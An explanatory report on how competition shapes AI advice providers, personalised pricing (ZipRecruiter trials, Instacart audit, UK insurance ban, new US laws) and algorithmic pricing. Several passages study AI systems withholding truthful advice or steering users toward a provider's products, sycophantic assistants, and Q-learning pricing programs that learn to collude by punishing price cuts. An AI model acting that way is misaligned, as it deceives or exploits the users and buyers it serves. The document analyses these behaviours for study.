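A provider's incentive to lie also depends on whether it has to win the user to get paid. In Collina and colleagues' model, providers benefit from what the user does no matter whose advice led to it. If only the provider that the doctor consulted earned the commission, a rival could take all the business by lying slightly less. Rivals would keep doing this until nobody lied, much as two shops undercut each other on price. But this only works if the doctor notices who lies less. Otherwise, providers may compete on something else, such as how pleasant their systems are to talk to.

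### Do real models differ enough?

Collina and colleagues tested the market alignment condition on three datasets. Two of the tests simulate developers that all try to match the user's goals but make different mistakes. On ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate 1,000 actions as an ordinary person with common sense would, and treated these ratings as the user's goals. They then had a language model reword the instructions in 100 ways, and treated each version as a provider. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, they used real people's average ratings as the user's goals and again used 100 versions of a prompt as the providers.

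| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in mean squared error, best weighted mix compared with best single provider | 52% | 75% |
| The same, if the weights must add up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
| Providers with a weight above zero in the best mix | about 18 of 100 | about 26 of 100 |

A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single provider. The weights therefore matter, but the theorems apply even if nobody knows them. The guarantee depends on the error rather than its square, so a 52% fall in mean squared error amounts to a fall of only about 31% in the typical error. The theorems also use the largest error over all actions and situations, which could be much bigger than the typical one.

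The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains survey answers from Americans and from nine language models on subjects such as gender, race and climate. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of several surveys, Collina and colleagues looked for the mix of models whose answers came closest to that person's. The best mix consistently came closer than the best single model, and adding models generally helped. These providers were real models instead of variations on one prompt, so this is better evidence about the market. However, the test measures whether models share someone's opinions, and a company's wish to sell more drugs or to keep people talking wouldn't show up in its model's survey answers.

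The researchers also calculated equilibria for small artificial markets with up to six providers, in which the user picks the best one. The user usually did better than the theory guarantees and otherwise did exactly as well. In most of the markets, the outcome improved greatly when a second provider joined the first. In one market, fans of different film genres acted as providers and recommended films to an average viewer. When the providers took turns improving their offers, about a quarter of the groups tested reached a better outcome than the worst equilibrium. But biased advice could do little harm in parts of this market, such as comedies, where average viewers gave the best film a score of 0.84 and the second-best 0.83.

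Independent mistakes also cancel out slowly. Collina and colleagues derive how many providers are enough if each provider's goals equal the user's plus random error and all providers get equal weight. By their formula, 530 providers are enough for a 95% chance of keeping *ε* below 0.1 with 10 possible actions and 100 possible situations. Fewer may be enough with better weights or smaller errors. But mistakes that all developers share, such as those caused by training on similar data, don't cancel out however many developers there are.

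### One model for each user, or one for everyone

A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to many users who want different things. It compares a market in which providers can treat each user differently, as a chatbot with a memory can, with one in which each provider must offer everyone the same model. The second market resembles one for models that anyone can download or use anonymously.

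Their condition for this setting, *weak market alignment*, applies the original idea to each user separately. Each provider's payoff must be a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and each user's goals must be close to a weighted mix of the providers' parts for that user. If this condition holds and providers can personalise their systems, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a fully aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. Personalisation lets a provider offer one user better advice without changing what it tells anyone else, so providers compete for each user separately.

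With a single model for everyone, the same condition allows equilibria in which nobody learns anything. The proof uses an abstract example, which can be illustrated with two rival firms that each want to know which of 20 suppliers is reliable. Finding the right one is worth 1 to a firm, choosing a wrong one is worth 0, and not buying is worth 0.1. Two AI providers know the answer. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if firm 1 finds the right supplier and 0.75 if firm 2 doesn't buy. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the firms swapped.

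| Who learns the answer | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both firms | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If each provider must give both firms the same answer, revealing the answer would reduce that provider's payoff from 0.75 to 0.25, so both providers stay silent. If providers can personalise their answers, provider 1 tells firm 1, which raises provider 1's payoff to 1. Provider 2 then does better by telling firm 2. Both firms end up fully informed, and each provider gets 0.25 instead of the 0.75 it would have got if both had stayed silent.

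Collina and colleagues compare this with the result of Thisse and Vives, in which rival shops personalise prices although both would earn more if neither did. Earlier research on persuasion found that a single sender can use private messages to exploit each receiver individually, just as a monopolist can use personalised prices to exploit each customer. When senders compete, the same ability to treat people differently can help users.

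One model for everyone can still work under a stricter condition, *strong market alignment*, which requires each provider's goals to be close to a weighted mix of the users' goals. If providers can also reveal everything they know, every user does well, because better information helps every user and therefore helps the provider. If they can't, a provider can ask users at the start what kind of user they are and adapt its advice. Users have no reason to lie, because an honest answer gets them the advice that suits them best.

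When all users receive the same advice, a new user can leave existing users worse off. In one example, a single provider shares its only user's goals and tells that user the truth, giving them a payoff of 1. Then a second user arrives whom the provider wants to discourage from acting. Because both users would hear the same thing, the provider stops revealing anything, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised advice, a new user doesn't weaken the guarantee for existing users.

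Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA again, this time treating demographic groups as the users, to test which condition is easier to meet. Weighted mixes of the models matched the groups' answers better than any single model did, though some groups were consistently harder to match. Among groups defined by political views, the hardest to match were people who described themselves as very conservative. The error for strong market alignment was about 30–40% larger than for the other condition, and the guarantee multiplies that error by a factor that is large when no provider gives much weight to a particular group. With only one model, this factor was about 7 for the best model and more than 10,000 for the worst. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 could leave a user up to 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7 worse off on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models greatly reduced the factor.

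The test counts users as better off when a model is more likely to give the answer their group prefers. A sycophantic assistant that repeated each group's views would score very well. The results show that combinations of models can reflect many people's opinions, but not that competition gives those people good advice.

### Competition for users' data

In both papers by Collina and colleagues, what providers know doesn't depend on how many people use their systems. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2023), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, study two platforms that learn from their users. Each platform chooses a trial-and-error method for learning which recommendations work, and users choose between the platforms. They find that competition doesn't fully align the platforms with users, whether or not the platforms share data.

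When platforms don't share data, people have a reason to join the one everyone else uses. Suppose platform A's learning method would give users recommendations worth 9 if all of them joined, but only 5 to someone who joined alone. Platform B has a poorer method, but it already has all the users and gives them recommendations worth 7. Everyone would be better off if they all moved to A, but anyone who moved alone would drop from 7 to 5. A rival with better intentions or a better method may therefore put little pressure on an established platform.

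Sharing the data removes that obstacle but creates another. A platform sometimes has to recommend something untested to find out whether it is good. When both platforms learn from the result, each user would rather use the platform that always recommends whatever currently looks best and let others try the untested options. Competition for users then discourages experiments, and recommendations improve more slowly for everyone. A rule that forced AI companies to share user data could therefore make switching easier but still leave users with worse advice than they could have had.

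### Competition over which model to offer

Many companies that deploy AI systems choose from models built by other companies. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market with model developers, platforms that each adopt one model, and users who pick the platform that suits them best. A platform's payoff depends on how many users it attracts and how well its model serves them. Users can judge quality perfectly, so there is no deception in this market.

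Even so, a new model can make users worse off on average. In one of their examples, there are two platforms and two equally large groups of users, and the models have these scores:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Value to group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With only the first two models available, one platform adopts model 1 and attracts group A, while the other adopts model 2 and attracts group B. Users get 0.85 on average. When model 3 becomes available, the platform serving group A switches to it because it scores slightly higher. The other platform would earn 0.40 by staying with model 2 and keeping group B, but it earns 0.42 by adopting model 3 and taking half of each group. Group A gains 0.01, group B loses 0.03, and the average falls to 0.84.

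The loss in this example is small, but both platforms now offer the same model, and the guarantee in Collina and colleagues' theory depends on differences between providers. Wei and colleagues also cite Manish Raghavan's finding that competition tends to make generative AI output more alike, though stronger competition partly counteracts this.

In another of their examples, adding a third platform reduces users' average payoff from about 0.215 to 0.210, because the platforms keep switching models in response to one another and never settle. In an experiment with five image-generating models and six groups of simulated users with different tastes, however, users' average payoff rose as the number of platforms grew from one to six, though it never reached the best level the available models could have provided. Adding models increased variety only when the new models were sufficiently different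 from the existing ones.

### What the guarantees depend on

Collina and colleagues' guarantees hold only if providers commit to how their systems will behave. Without commitment, each drug company's system would recommend its own drug to every patient, so the doctor would learn nothing and get 6 instead of 10. Collina and colleagues argue that a model with fixed weights is a reasonable example of commitment because retraining it is slow and expensive, but that the assumption may fit less well as AI agents remember more and change over time. A deployer can also change a system's instructions or the products it promotes without retraining the model, so the system a hospital uses in June may have different priorities from the one it tested in January.

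Users must also know how each provider's system behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. A doctor who uses a system's advice may eventually see whether patients recover, but someone who asks about a pension could wait thirty years to find out whether the advice was good. Experiments discussed later suggest that people often don't notice steering as it happens. An employer or an independent tester could compare systems on users' behalf, which would fit the version of the game in which the user tests every provider and then picks one. But providers would then have a reason to do well on the test, though not necessarily in ordinary use.

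Providers have to find their best responses to one another, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler games. The example of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer shows what can happen when advisers don't take one another into account. Companies that watch their rivals closely may behave more as the theory assumes, but they may also learn to cooperate with those rivals.

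The theory rules out gains only when one provider changes its behavior alone, so it doesn't show what happens if providers agree to withhold information. Whether they would gain from such an agreement depends on the example. The two AI providers that advise rival firms get 1.5 between them when they stay silent and 0.5 when both firms learn the answer, so they would gain by agreeing to stay silent. The two drug companies get 27 between them when the doctor is badly informed and 35 when the doctor knows the truth, so they have no joint reason to deceive. A single company that sold both drugs would also give honest advice, because it would earn 15 whichever drug the doctor prescribed. It could still charge a monopoly price for the drugs or the advice, but these models don't include prices.

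## What happens when sellers personalise prices: field trials, shop audits and bans

In theory, personalised prices can help or harm buyers, depending on how many people buy, who else sells to them and what each seller knows. Measuring the effect requires a company to charge similar customers different prices and let outsiders publish the results. ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs and look for candidates, agreed to both.

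### The ZipRecruiter trials

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes two trials that ZipRecruiter ran in 2015 with small employers who had not signed up before. The company had been charging such employers $99 a month. In the first trial, 7,867 employers each saw one of ten monthly prices, picked at random, from $19 to $399. Sign-ups fell much more slowly than the price rose. At $99, 24% of employers signed up, and at $399, 11% did, so average monthly revenue per employer shown the price rose from about $24 to $44. Because an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, it could have made more profit by charging far more than $99.

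Random prices show how a whole group responds. To set a price for each employer, Dubé and Misra used what employers had typed in while registering, such as their state, the kind of job and the benefits on offer. They turned 12 such answers into 133 yes-or-no variables. A machine-learning method then picked out the variables that best predicted whether an employer would sign up and how much the price mattered to that decision. For an employer with answers *x*, the personal price was the price *p* with the highest expected revenue:

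*p* × probability of signing up, given *p* and *x*

Dubé and Misra averaged this over 100 versions of the model, each fitted to a differently weighted copy of the data, so that the price accounted for uncertainty in the model's estimates.

The most profitable single price under the same model was $327. The personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. About a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price in the first trial, and ZipRecruiter's managers decided to cap personal prices at $499. The second trial tested the capped prices on new employers.

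| | $99 for everyone | $249 for everyone | Personal prices up to $499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Share who signed up | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Revenue per employer | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |
| Revenue the model had predicted | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |

The predictions for both new pricing schemes were within a dollar of the results. Personal prices earned 84% more than the old price and 10% more than a flat price of $249. The 10% gain is less certain. Dubé and Misra put the chance that personal prices really earned more than the flat price at 87%.

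### Lower prices for most, a loss overall

Dubé and Misra compare uncapped personal prices with the single price of $327 in their main estimates of how buyers fared. With personal prices, profit per employer rises by 19% and buyers' total surplus falls by 25%, although 63% of employers see a price below $327.

The six headphone shoppers from the earlier example show how all of this can be true at once. If a pair costs $40 to supply, the most profitable single price for those six is $300, which only the music enthusiast and the audiophile will pay. If the seller instead charges each shopper 90% of the most they would pay, five of the six pay less than $300 and gain $80 between them. The audiophile pays $450, which is $150 more than before. Profit rises from $520 to $930, and the buyers' combined surplus falls from $200 to $130.

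At ZipRecruiter, personalised pricing could lower an employer's price by at most $201, from $327 to $126, but it raised a few prices by thousands of dollars. The employers who got the increases valued the service most and so had the most surplus to lose. Employers lost about $24 each on average, while the company gained less than $8 per employer. The theory of monopoly pricing predicts a combined loss like this when personalised prices don't increase sales, and here about 12% of employers would sign up under either uniform or personalised prices.

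With prices capped at $499, profit still rises by 8%, but buyers' surplus falls by only 2% instead of 25%. Most of the larger loss therefore comes from prices above $499, which no real customer ever saw.

The choice of baseline matters even more. CCIA, the technology trade association, cites the trials as evidence that over 60% of customers "would have paid less" under personalised pricing. That figure compares personalised prices with a baseline of $327, which Dubé and Misra chose because they expected a maturing company to find its most profitable price eventually. Employers had been paying $99, and every price the model recommended was higher than that.

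ZipRecruiter soon raised its price for everyone to $249, and kept it there until at least 2021. We can roughly estimate what this cost employers by applying the kind of bounds that Thereze and Vaidya recommend to the second trial. The 15% of employers who would still sign up at $249 each lost $150 a month, and the other 8% who would have signed up at $99 lost at most that much. Averaged over all employers, the loss was between $22.50 and $34.50 a month. By Dubé and Misra's estimate, going from $249 to the capped personal prices would have cost employers another $12 on average. The first trial, which used no personal data to set prices, probably did more to raise what customers paid than personalisation would have.

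Small companies with part-time staff were the most likely to see a price below $327, and larger ones with full-time staff and generous benefits were the least likely. Someone who cares most about the buyers who get least from a market could therefore prefer personalised prices. The harmonic mean, one measure that gives those buyers much more weight, was 39% higher under the uncapped personalised prices than under the single price.

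Dubé and Misra also asked what would happen if a law limited which data ZipRecruiter could use. They sorted the variables into six groups and calculated prices for 62 combinations of them. In every case, buyers had between 13% and about 30% less surplus than at $327. Bergemann and colleagues had proved that some ways of grouping customers make buyers better off, but ZipRecruiter couldn't form any such grouping from the data it had. Using less data didn't always help buyers. They lost almost $1 more per employer when prices depended only on job benefits than when prices also depended on the type of company and the number of vacancies. Removing the employer's state or the job category did help them.

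These results come from one company whose managers expected no response from competing job sites. Its customers also had little chance to manipulate their prices, because they saw a price only after registering and a false answer would have spoiled the candidate matching they were paying for. Dubé and Misra warn that shoppers in ordinary consumer markets may notice personalised prices more easily and resent them more.

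### What changes when sellers have rivals

In *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons*, Dubé, Fang and colleagues (2017) varied the prices of two competing cinemas at the same time, using random discounts that a mobile phone company sent to its customers. They compared targeting people by their current location with targeting them by their past locations. Each cinema could raise its profit by sending coupons to people near the other one, but gained less if the other did the same.

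The researchers then estimated what prices the cinemas would settle on if both targeted their coupons. Competition made targeting by current location less profitable, because each cinema wanted to offer its biggest discounts to people near the other. It made targeting by past location more profitable, because both cinemas wanted to charge the same people more. If free to use either kind of data or both, each cinema would have used past locations alone. This fits Corts's theoretical point that price wars break out when rivals disagree about which customers to charge more. It also suggests that companies that can choose their data may avoid the kind that starts a price war. The experiment covered only off-peak cinema tickets, and its main results concern profits, so it offers less evidence on how filmgoers fared.

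A more recent estimate comes from Liftago, a taxi platform in Prague where drivers compete for every trip. Each interested driver offers a price and a waiting time, the passenger picks an offer or declines them all, and the platform keeps 10% of the fare. Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues (summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*) used 1.9 million ride requests from 2016 to 2018 to estimate how much each passenger minded paying and waiting. They then simulated what would happen if the platform set the prices itself, first without data about individual passengers and then with it.

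| | Platform replaces drivers' bids with its own price for each trip | Platform then personalises that price |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers' surplus | falls by about a third | falls by another 2–3% |
| Platform's profit | nearly triples | rises by 8% |
| Drivers' profit | falls by about 75% | rises by 13% |

Ending competition between drivers harmed passengers more than ten times as much as using their data did. Most passengers (62.5%) gained from personal prices even though passengers as a whole lost, as also happened with buyers at ZipRecruiter. Surplus nearly tripled for the passengers most sensitive to both price and waiting time, and fell by about half for those least sensitive to them.

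Buchholz and colleagues also simulated a menu that charges everyone more for a faster pickup and uses no personal data. The menu earned the platform at least two-thirds of the extra profit it could get by personalising on waiting times alone, and left passengers slightly better off than a single price would. The simulations assume that drivers would accept a large pay cut without leaving, which is more plausible for a small platform like Liftago than for a dominant one. They also change the rules on one platform without modelling how rival platforms would respond.

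Car and home insurance in the United Kingdom provide the opposite test, because the regulator banned a form of personalised pricing in markets with many competing sellers. Insurers had been offering new customers cheap deals, then predicting which customers were unlikely to leave and raising their prices at each renewal, a practice known as *price walking*. Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer more than they would quote the same person as a new customer, though they can still charge more for higher risks.

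*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) compares prices before and after the ban. Existing home insurance customers paid an average of £95 more than new ones before the ban and £49 more after it. Inflation was high during this period, and the average price of car insurance rose by £111 for new customers and £23 for existing ones. After accounting for inflation and other influences, Chan and colleagues estimate that the ban lowered car insurance prices by an average of £6.63 per policy. They find no significant effect on home insurance prices.

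The theory of switching costs predicts roughly this pattern, with a large change in who pays and a small change in the average price. People who used to switch every year lost the discounts that people who stayed had been paying for. The average saving is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate the total for car insurance over ten years at between £163 million and £3.0 billion. They work for the regulator that wrote the ban, and they couldn't tell whether insurers had offset the ban by changing the product. Limits on cover rose, which is good for customers, but so did the compulsory excess on car policies, which is the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves.

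### What auditors have found in shops

Two people who see different prices for the same product have not necessarily found personalised pricing. Three practices can look alike to a shopper.

| Practice | What decides the price | Do two people see different prices at the same moment? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random price test | Chance | Yes | ZipRecruiter's first trial |
| Dynamic pricing | Supply and demand at the time | No | An air fare that rises as the plane fills |
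| Personalised pricing | Data about the buyer | Yes | ZipRecruiter's second trial |

The best-known shop audit, *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), examined prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, ran it with the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers across the United States filled baskets with the same items from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent in usable results, from five tests at Target and Safeway stores.

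Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. For whole baskets the gap was about 7%.

Everyone shopped at the same time, so changes in demand can't explain the price differences. In one test, 14 volunteers in the same room got similar results to the others, so location can't explain the differences either. The researchers found no significant link between prices and shoppers' age, sex, race, income or past use of Instacart. A sample of 193 could miss a small effect, and Instacart holds customer data that the researchers didn't collect. Still, the pattern looks like a random price test, and Instacart said it was one.

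CBS (2025) quoted Instacart as saying that ten retailers ran such tests in its app and that prices never changed in real time. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks later. The Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) that Instacart had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and that it denied using dynamic pricing or customers' personal information. It declined to say how many customers the tests had affected.

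Groundwork Collaborative calculated that price differences of this size could amount to about $1,200 a year for a family of four, or 7% of what Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. The estimate compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. A family's high and low prices should largely cancel out over a year if chance decides each price, but not if the software keeps placing the same family in the expensive group. The audit can't show whether the tests raised the average price.

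A random test can still lead to higher prices later, as it did at ZipRecruiter. Instacart got its pricing software by buying Eversight in 2022. It told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1% to 3% and their margins on extra sales by 2% to 5%. It also advertised tools for targeting offers at particular customers, such as new customers or those who lived near a competing store. The audit found no sign that personal data affected the prices it recorded, but Instacart had much of what it would need to set prices using such data.

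Instacart's customers may have lost more to service fees, which were unrelated to the tests. That same month, the company agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had advertised free delivery without clearly disclosing these fees. The fees added as much as 15% to an order, about twice the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. Instacart denied wrongdoing.

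The FTC has also studied companies that supply pricing tools to retailers, and it published its first findings in January 2025. It drew on internal documents from several suppliers, which together had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. Their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, abandoned baskets and even mouse movements. The FTC illustrated the practice with invented cases to protect business secrets. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results, which is steering, since no price changes. The findings show what the tools can do, but not how many people have paid more because of them. CCIA cites the same study as evidence that retailers mostly use such tools to send discounts to infrequent and price-sensitive shoppers.

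Other evidence comes from individual cases, including several in Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). A reporter in San Francisco changed a web browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less for people in Phoenix. This is pricing by group, because everyone in Phoenix would get the lower price. New York City's council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone battery was low. The supermarket chain Kroger denies advocates' claims that it uses personal data to set prices. Smalley concludes that people widely suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies of surveillance pricing, but that public evidence is limited.

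### The new laws

American lawmakers have acted without waiting for better evidence. The table shows where their legislation stood in late 2026. The status of every ban comes from Smalley's report of 13 November.

| Place | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Makes sellers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price | In force since November 2025 |
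| New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland | Ban surveillance pricing | Enacted |
| Seattle | Bans surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Bans surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November 2026, not yet in effect |
| New York State | Bans surveillance pricing | Passed in June 2026, still awaiting the governor's signature |

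New York State's disclosure law took effect after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from a retailers' association. The law requires sellers to tell shoppers when their price is personalised, but not whether other people pay more or less. A later state bill would go further, though its supporters worry that Governor Kathy Hochul could weaken it even if she signs it, because New York governors can amend bills that the legislature has passed.

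The federal government has moved more slowly. The FTC published a draft policy on personalised pricing in August 2026. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more or pay some workers less.

New York City's bill exempts "bona fide discounts" that are legitimate and transparent, including loyalty schemes and reductions for students and veterans. If the city counts any coupon as a bona fide discount, the ban will be easy to avoid, because a seller can personalise prices through coupons alone, as the earlier example of the $3 list price showed. The exemption will mostly protect ordinary group pricing if the city requires discounts to be open to everyone who meets a published condition.

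A ban on charging people different prices for the same product also doesn't prevent steering. An AI agent could show wealthier users more expensive products without changing any prices, a possibility discussed in the section on assistants with a conflict of interest.

### The argument over bans

Supporters of the bans make moral and economic arguments. *Your Data, Their Profit*, Groundwork Collaborative's testimony to Congress, argues that people deserve fair prices and that surveillance pricing violates this principle by definition. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed, argues that shoppers have always had the advantage of being anonymous when a shop sets its price, and that surveillance pricing takes this away. Groundwork Collaborative adds that people can't compare shops if they don't know what each one will charge them.

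The economists Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer reject the claim that personalised discounts help people who couldn't otherwise afford a product. If a shop charges $2.65 for eggs to someone who would pay at most $2.65, that person gets the eggs but is no better off. The Sling, an online magazine on competition policy, has also published the argument that surveillance pricing raises profit margins in concentrated markets without setting off a price war. A dominant company could match its rivals' prices for customers who compare them, or on products people use to judge whether a shop is cheap, and charge more otherwise.

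CCIA replies that Sicard and Singer assume a shop that knows the most each customer will pay and has no competitors. Real shops have to guess, and guessing too high loses the whole sale, while guessing too low loses only a few cents. For example, a shop that pays $2.50 for eggs may think a customer's limit is equally likely to be $2.80 or $3.00. It earns 30 cents by charging $2.80, but only 25 cents on average by charging $3.00. CCIA also argues that a shop can't charge more than the price at the next shop plus the cost of getting there, and that American grocers' net profits of about 2% show how little they can extract.

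The point about guessing has good support. Even with all its data, ZipRecruiter would have earned only 30% of the profit from perfect price discrimination by using its model. The 2% figure is weaker evidence, because it is a grocer's profit after rent, staff and all other costs. A grocer with a small net profit can still charge much more for a carton of eggs than it paid for the carton.

CCIA's argument about competition relies on theory that applies only when nearly everyone buys from some seller and each buyer likes a second seller's product almost as much. The theory also requires that sellers know their customers about equally well and set their prices independently, and that buyers see what each seller would charge them.

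Too many employers probably stay out of ZipRecruiter's market for Rhodes and Zhou's theory to predict that they gain from personalised prices. In the theory's examples with two sellers, buyers lose from personalised prices once somewhere between 18% and 29% of them stay out of the market. At $327, only 12% of the employers who saw ZipRecruiter's price would have signed up. Some of the other 88% presumably advertised elsewhere, so the share who stayed out of the market was smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for the theory to predict a gain. At Liftago, passengers would complete only 47% of requested trips if the platform charged a single price, though they would make many of the other trips some other way.

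Groceries do better on the first condition, and in a city many people also have a second supermarket nearby. But someone buying 20 items would have to look up 20 personal prices at each shop to know which was cheaper. The shops may not set their prices independently either, because ten retailers ran price tests through the same company, Instacart. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two sellers and varies how similar their algorithms' predictions are. In the model, more similar predictions lead the sellers to charge the same price more often and leave consumers worse off.

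British car insurance comes closer to the theory than either. The law requires drivers to have insurance, so nearly everyone buys it, and many companies offer much the same product. Loyal customers still overpaid, because their insurer knew they rarely shopped around and they never saw the lower prices its rivals would have offered. The case for bans is therefore strongest where people have no good alternative or seldom check one. It is weakest where people routinely compare sellers that know them about equally well, as someone with two ride-hailing apps can do before every trip.

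## What happens when rivals let software set prices

Having more than one seller protects buyers only if the sellers undercut each other whenever that would win a customer. Many sellers now leave this decision to software. In 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had already automated their prices, according to a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

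Rivals would usually earn more if they all stopped undercutting one another. Competition law forbids them from agreeing to do so, but it mostly tolerates *tacit collusion*, in which each company keeps its prices high, without any discussion, because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts them. Regulators have been lenient partly because they thought people would rarely manage to collude this way.

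### Learning to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple pricing programs could collude. They simulated a market with two firms that sold similar products, each costing $1 to supply. In every period, each firm's program picked one of 15 prices. Two firms that maximized only their current-period profit would each charge about $1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about $1.92.

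Under the simulation's demand formula, each firm earns about 34 cents per potential customer when both charge $1.92, and 22 cents when both charge $1.47. A firm that drops to $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.92 earns 41 cents. It therefore gains 7 cents once, but loses more than 11 cents in each later period that retaliation keeps both prices at $1.47.

The programs used *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error in which a program keeps a table of how good each action has turned out to be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so there were 225 situations, 15 possible prices in each, and 3,375 entries in the table. Each entry estimates all the profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with each period's profit counting 5% less than the one before. After every period, the program updates one entry:

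new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

The *learning rate* *α* sets how much weight new experience gets. Suppose it is 0.15, the old estimate is 5.00, the program has just earned 0.30, and the best estimate in the new situation is 6.00, or 5.70 after discounting. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.70) = 5.15. The programs start with no information about the market and can't communicate. They choose prices at random at first and gradually shift to whichever price has the highest estimate.

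In 1,000 runs, the programs ended up with an average of 85% of the extra profit a monopolist could make. The figure stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and watched the other. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program responded by dropping to about $1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This retaliation made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that retaliation was impossible, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

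They also varied the market, mostly one feature at a time.

| Simulated market | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Two firms, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Having more rivals helps buyers when software sets prices, but less than when people set them. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, though some later experiments found more collusion in larger groups.

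### Would this happen outside a simulation?

The most serious objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Prices start to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. But a program trained against one opponent doesn't collude as well with another at first. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the maximum. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its earlier level.

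The simulated firms also ran the same kind of program, which may make it easier to coordinate. Real companies use different software, and other researchers have found that an algorithm's design affects how far prices rise. Better forecasts can undermine collusion, because a firm that knows demand is about to peak has more to gain from undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) tests programs that can anticipate such changes. The programs learn by trial and error to adjust to the larger gain from undercutting during booms, much as the theory of collusion predicts. A changing market therefore doesn't necessarily stop them from colluding, but both studies use simulated customers and programs that learn slowly.

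### Higher prices without collusion

Software can also raise prices when nobody retaliates and nothing has to be learned. Suppose shop A on the street changes its price once a week, while shop B's software responds within the hour. B's best response to a price of *a* is still (*t* + *a*)/2, as it was when both shops set their prices at the same time. But A now knows that for every $2 it adds to its own price, B will add $1. This makes a high price less risky. With *t* = $80, A's profit is

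*a* × (240 − *a*)/320

which is highest at $120, and B responds with $100.

| | Both set prices at the same time | B responds to A |
|---|---|---|
| A's price | $80 | $120 |
| B's price | $80 | $100 |
| A's profit | $40 | $45 |
| B's profit | $40 | $62.50 |
| Buyers' average surplus | $100 | $71 |

A would rather be the faster one, but it earns more by staying slower than it would by matching B's speed, so it has little reason to catch up.

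*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) presents a theory in which simple pricing rules can raise prices even when every firm acts competitively. The theory is based on the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. MacKay and Brown told the UK competition authority that some of these retailers updated prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The faster ones reacted to the slower ones and charged substantially less. Both fast and slow retailers' prices could be lower without the fast retailers' software, even though a shopper who sees a fast retailer's low price might conclude that its software is good for buyers.

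A ban on collusion wouldn't affect this practice, because each company is only doing the best it can given how quickly the others respond.

### German petrol stations

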